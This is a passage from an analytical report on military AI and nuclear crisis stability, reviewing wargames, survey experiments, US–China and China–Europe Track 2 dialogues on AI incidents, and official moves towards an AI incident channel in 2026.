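Real leaders would more often resemble the uninformed group. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) points out that governments have reasons to keep military AI secret and that even its developers cannot fully explain its outputs. A government can display a new missile in a parade, but revealing how its warning software works might help a rival deceive it. Lonergan also thinks an adversary may doubt reassurances if it is unsure whether leaders can still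 stop a decision they have delegated to a machine.

CSIS acknowledges several of these limits, including that it had few observations and that players' age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results. It proposes testing further groups against rivals with no AI or with more of it. It also concedes that experts are often wrong and may not recognise change, and would like to compare them with the public and include more players from outside the United States.

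Players may have applied their beliefs about real countries to the fictional ones. Reddie and colleagues found that players in another game treated an unlabelled large country at the top of the map as Russia. Purple State, a powerful country in a maritime dispute with an American-style treaty ally, could easily have suggested China. Players who had no estimate of Purple State's AI may have relied on whatever they believed about Chinese AI.

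### How people respond to a rival's automation

Survey experiments have larger samples and show that people can treat a rival's AI differently from its human forces. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only humans operated it.

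This is some evidence that a rival's AI can make people more inclined to escalate. That may be because people blame the rival's leaders for choosing to rely on a machine. It may also be because they expect a faulty system to fail again, while a commander can discipline an officer who makes a mistake.

People may also be more willing to back down when facing a machine than when facing a human. For *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that Russia had an automated system that would launch if its sensors detected an intervention, while others read that humans remained in control.

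Automation made members of the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It also made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their own estimates when they could not reason with the decision-maker. The result is uncertain because the sample of politicians was small and because respondents had no doubt that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to consider that Russia might be bluffing.

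Automated threats could also provoke the country they are meant to intimidate. In experiments reported in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), automated threats made the public more supportive of military spending than vague threats that did not mention nuclear weapons. Members of the public, but not politicians, also thought automation made an accidental nuclear attack more likely. Americans react similarly to a rival's AI weapons. A Gallup survey of 3,128 adults found that support for building such weapons rose to 53 per cent if another country was believed to be working on them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

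The experts wanted to retaliate after a rival's AI had killed people, while the members of parliament were deciding whether to risk a nuclear attack. Assumptions about a rival's AI could therefore push players towards restraint when they are trying to prevent harm and towards escalation when they are responding to it. The CSIS games included both kinds of decision but varied only what players knew about the AI.

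A stronger version of the exercise would give players a rival with no AI, known AI or unknown AI. Before each move, players would write down how they expected the rival's system to classify it. A second team would then see a working classifier's output and decide how to respond, so researchers could compare the predictions with what happened. CSIS wants American and Chinese officials to discuss these problems before a crisis over Taiwan.

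To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups, each group would need 64 independent players. Players who discuss the exercise in rooms of seven are not independent, so with the same correlation of 0.1 between players in a room, three groups would need about 307 players in 44 rooms. That many rooms fits within the dozens to hundreds of sessions that Rautenbach proposes for experimental wargames, but 307 is more than ten times the number of players CSIS had.

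## Exercises with participants from rival states

A few institutions have brought experts from rival states together to work through AI incidents. In the CSIS games, by contrast, players had to guess how Purple State would interpret their moves, and in the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game Americans played China's leaders. The joint exercises usually take place in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different states. In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials also attend.

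An exercise with teams named after rival states is joint in this sense only if it includes participants from those states. Harvard's Davis Center describes Red Horizon 2018, a crisis exercise for up to 70 senior people from government, the armed forces and industry. Organisers assigned them to American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams, so a player on the Chinese team did not have to be Chinese. An AI incident brought the American team close to starting a nuclear war, while the other teams carried on negotiating and learned of it only in the debrief. A game with one live team could not have shown that the others were unaware of the incident. But to learn how Chinese officials might interpret American behaviour, organisers need people who know those officials.

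### What people from the rival state can add

If an American player withdraws a patrol ship to show restraint, a Chinese participant can say how it looked from the other side. Participants can also discover that they assume different standards. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, describes a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level". The Americans could not believe that anyone would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. The former senior American official who told the story thought the remark might have been a joke. Even so, Americans playing China would probably have applied an American standard without noticing.

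In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion of the institution's dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, Jacquelyn Schneider explains that the American and Chinese teams took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider, who led the wargame on cyber attacks and nuclear command, designed many of the American ones. The differences between the two sides' scenarios helped show which dangers each considered most serious, though the speakers did not say what those differences were.

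### Ground rules for talking to a rival

Because the talks are unofficial, participants can discuss a war between their countries without committing their governments to anything. They also speak more freely if nobody will quote them. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said the organisers published nothing about it for the first few years. He also said that dinners and side conversations had built personal relationships that participants could rely on when the pandemic forced them to meet online.

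Organisers usually disguise the countries. Schneider wrote scenarios in which either the United States or China could have caused the accident, so participants could examine the danger without defending their own government. But when a country is invented, as Purple State was, players know little about it that could help them doubt a false warning.

Agreed definitions matter more in exercises between rival states than in exercises within one country. In about 2020, Shanahan joined the US-Chinese talks that DefenseScoop describes. He found that the two sides were misunderstanding each other about lethal autonomous weapons, and they understood the difference only after both had written down their definitions. One recurring problem was that the Americans said "system" where the Chinese used a term that translated as "platform".

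The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, said they were encouraged by the glossary of nuclear terms that five nuclear powers had agreed in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The teams did not always aim for a single definition. Dong Ting, of the same centre, said that for "meaningful human control" they tried to map how each country's technology and security culture shaped its understanding of the phrase. Without that work, American and Chinese players in an exercise could both promise to keep a human in the loop and mean different things.

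Before the early rounds, each side also circulated memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful documents of the dialogue. If each side believes the other is rushing ahead without understanding the technology's faults, it has a reason to cut corners on safety too. The memos partly removed that reason by showing each side that the other knew about the faults.

### Proving that an AI incident was an accident

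The best-documented joint role-play concerned a conventional weapon. In the series DefenseScoop describes, a weapon belonging to one of two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot. The players had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and that nobody had intended the attack. They quickly concluded that in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, neither side would believe the other.

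DefenseScoop does not name the organisers or say when they ran the role-play, how many people took part, or who played which country. The series appears to be separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because its participants had taken up AI in about 2018 and that dialogue began in October 2019. The main account comes from the former American official, who considered the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" because it showed them that general principles were not enough. The article does not include any Chinese participant's view of the exercise.

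The players' conclusion is nevertheless sound, because a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose the victim's leaders initially put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent, and the other government would claim an accident 90 per cent of the time after a real accident and 60 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the chance of an accident only to about 27 per cent.

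Evidence that is hard to fake would help much more. If the government could produce convincing technical records after half of accidents, but could forge them after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, producing them would raise the rival's estimate of the probability that the event was an accident from 27 to about 79 per cent. But the rival must already know enough about the system and its testing to judge those records, and a government cannot arrange that in the middle of a crisis.

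In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Xiao warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Investigators can question a pilot who makes a mistake, but even an algorithm's own engineers may not know why it failed. A rival could also learn how to defeat the system from the records that might reveal the cause.

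Participants in the "Green-Land" series drafted standards for testing and for investigating incidents. They did not expect either government to let the other's investigators in, so the standards would have to give each side some confidence that the other would find the cause of an incident and keep the weapon involved out of service until the fault was fixed. The American participants hoped to finalise the proposals in Thailand in May 2024.

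In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing official body for similar work. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. They would model it on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the talks are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some benefit.

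AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a hotline proposed by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. One government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang is particularly worried about automated cyber exchanges, in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack.

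The caller would still have to be believed, and someone would have to answer the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne also quotes, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. Freeman says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. American leaders with only minutes to judge a missile warning could easily mistake that silence for a sign of guilt.

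A false alarm of nuclear attack presents much the same difficulty. If American sensors wrongly showed Chinese missiles in flight, China's leaders could truthfully say that they had launched nothing, but they would probably say so during a real attack too. Useful evidence would have to come from another source, such as a second kind of sensor. The two sides would also have to establish whether any missiles had been launched, whereas in the "Green-Land" scenario they agreed that a weapon had killed someone and disagreed only about intent.

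### Scenarios in the Tsinghua dialogues

By June 2026 the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds. Its scenarios began as simple hypotheticals, intended to get participants away from prepared positions. According to Schneider, the scenarios covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-generated disinformation, military campaigns and "the intersection between AI and nuclear use". Schneider recalled that the nuclear subject came up in the first attempt, and that participants managed to discuss it although the organisers had not been sure they were ready.

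When the teams later met in person, the organisers switched to actual games, with Americans and Chinese on the same team. The players dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Lu also came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster but create uncertainties that could lead to escalation.

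Mixed teams are a good way to find dangers that both countries want to avoid, but they remove one of the main advantages of a joint exercise, which is seeing how players interpret a rival's ambiguous actions. An American and a Chinese player who plan a move together both know what it means. To test whether one side understands the other's signals, organisers would have to put the two nationalities on separate teams and show each only what its own sensors and diplomats report. Schneider said the games had also revealed disagreements and misperceptions, but did not give examples.

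The Chinese centre ran a second series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. In the maritime scenario, a military decision-support system misidentified civilian ships. Participants discussed poor training data, bias and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after such an incident. The land scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone, and whether the system's designers, its operators or those who oversaw the decision would be responsible for unintended harm.

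The participants recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement, and listed automation bias among the shared risks. The summary does not report individual players' decisions or describe disagreements in detail, so the scenarios seem to have served as case studies for discussion. The summary is evidence of what Chinese and European experts were willing to endorse together, but much weaker evidence of how they would act in a crisis.

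### Did any of them concern nuclear warning?

| Series | Participants | Scenarios described | Did players judge a warning of nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks described by DefenseScoop | American and Chinese | An algorithm's error kills the other country's pilot | No |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | American and Chinese | Conventional accidents, disinformation, AI and nuclear use | Not in any published description |
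| Tsinghua–Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Chinese and European | Misidentified civilian ships; AI weapons on land | No |

The early Brookings–Tsinghua scenario is the only one of these that clearly involved nuclear weapons. Schneider did not say whether "AI and nuclear use" meant a false alarm, a machine with launch authority or a conventional war that turned nuclear. No published account of the three series describes people from rival nuclear states deciding whether to believe a machine's warning of a missile attack. None of the series paired Americans with Russians or Indians with Pakistanis, so they provide no evidence about whether experts from those countries have tried such an exercise. Organisers may also have held one privately.

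Another dialogue came closer to the subject, but its summary does not mention an exercise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes four days of meetings in Beijing in October 2025. Experts and former officials from the United States and Asian countries other than China met current and former Chinese officials and experts to discuss "fail-safe" measures, which prevent the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. They considered whether AI, cyber attacks and systems in space could create new weaknesses, and how to give leaders more time to decide.

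Participants in Beijing favoured national reviews, in which each government checks its own nuclear systems and does not have to share the results. No government needs to prove anything to a rival, and a country that fixes a faulty warning system makes everyone safer. But a secret review would do little to help a rival judge a later claim that an alarm or a launch was a mistake.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, writes in an essay in the 2026 collection that joint work on nuclear warning is difficult partly because nuclear capabilities are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term. Sun recommends that the two countries build on principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks. Yet Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, and suggests breaking nuclear crises into steps to find the risks and acceptable limits at each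 one.

A joint exercise could follow that suggestion without using secret information if organisers invented both countries, their satellites and the satellites' error rates. One team would receive a false warning and could contact the other, which would know only that it had launched nothing. Some pairs of teams could only exchange messages, while others could also share data through a procedure agreed beforehand. Comparing the two groups would test whether the preparation that the "Green-Land" players wanted makes a denial more believable.

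### What sceptics doubt

The participants in these dialogues are unusual in having chosen to spend years talking to a rival, and many probably favour restraint already. Xiao Qian said that China has a pool of 20 to 30 experts for the Brookings dialogue, and Brookings describes both national teams as consistent over time. This continuity helps participants build trust, but a small group who know each other well may believe each other's explanations more readily than two governments would. Xiao spoke of having built trust "among our experts", but acknowledged that tension between the countries had limited progress.

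They may also be guarded. The Tsinghua centre does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and a participant with official connections may be reluctant to depart from the government's position even in private. At the Brookings event, nobody at first answered a journalist's question about how the two countries' military uses of AI differed. Schneider then said that nobody on the panel could speak for either side's military, and that the United States had published policies on the subject while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

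The organisers argue that scenarios are useful precisely because people are guarded, since a hypothetical accident raises questions that a prepared statement does not cover. The results also reach people in power through ties to government. The American participants in the "Green-Land" series met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of the dialogues as diplomacy, but they remain weak research evidence. A participant who expects officials to hear about a game may play more cautiously to reassure the rival, or more aggressively to deter it.

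Participants expect spying. The former official told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report would get it to the Chinese government faster. Shanahan understood the sceptics but thought the attempt worthwhile, and went into every meeting "with my eyes wide open". According to former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), official talks on AI safety also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

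This reply works well for testing standards and definitions, which the Americans want China to learn, but less well for a realistic exercise on nuclear warning. Fictional equipment protects technical secrets but doesn't hide how the players think. A rival who watched former American officials decide might learn which kinds of evidence make them hesitate and how long they wait for a second sensor. That knowledge could help the rival avoid causing a false alarm, but it could also help it disguise a real attack.

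### From expert talks to official statements

Participants believe their work has influenced governments. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. That summit led to the first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, said its members had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before the two presidents endorsed the principle. The timing is consistent with influence, but the governments had their own reasons to reach the same position.

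In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). That wording does not mention early warning, so it is open to Lin's objection that the human who decides may know only what an AI system reports.

Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom AsiaOne cites, considers the statement an important point of agreement, though both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation, and also proposes banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would require a human to authorise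 any AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's NC3. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals by mid-September 2026.

Official talks resumed under President Donald Trump. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that by September the two sides had discussed AI during economic consultations. Lonergan writes that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

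Xi's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China announced the same two steps but called the subject artificial intelligence. The wording could matter, because a false alarm from a narrow early-warning program might count as an AI incident but would hardly count as a superintelligence incident.

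Lonergan stresses that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification and will not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, which may still reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, a channel that officials practise using could be valuable even without a treaty. It would need a clear rule about who may answer, because the Chinese system responds slowly by Freeman's account.

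On 10 November Bessent still described the dialogue as a future event. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it was to take place in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) does not mention the dialogue or the alert channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, and that Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI.
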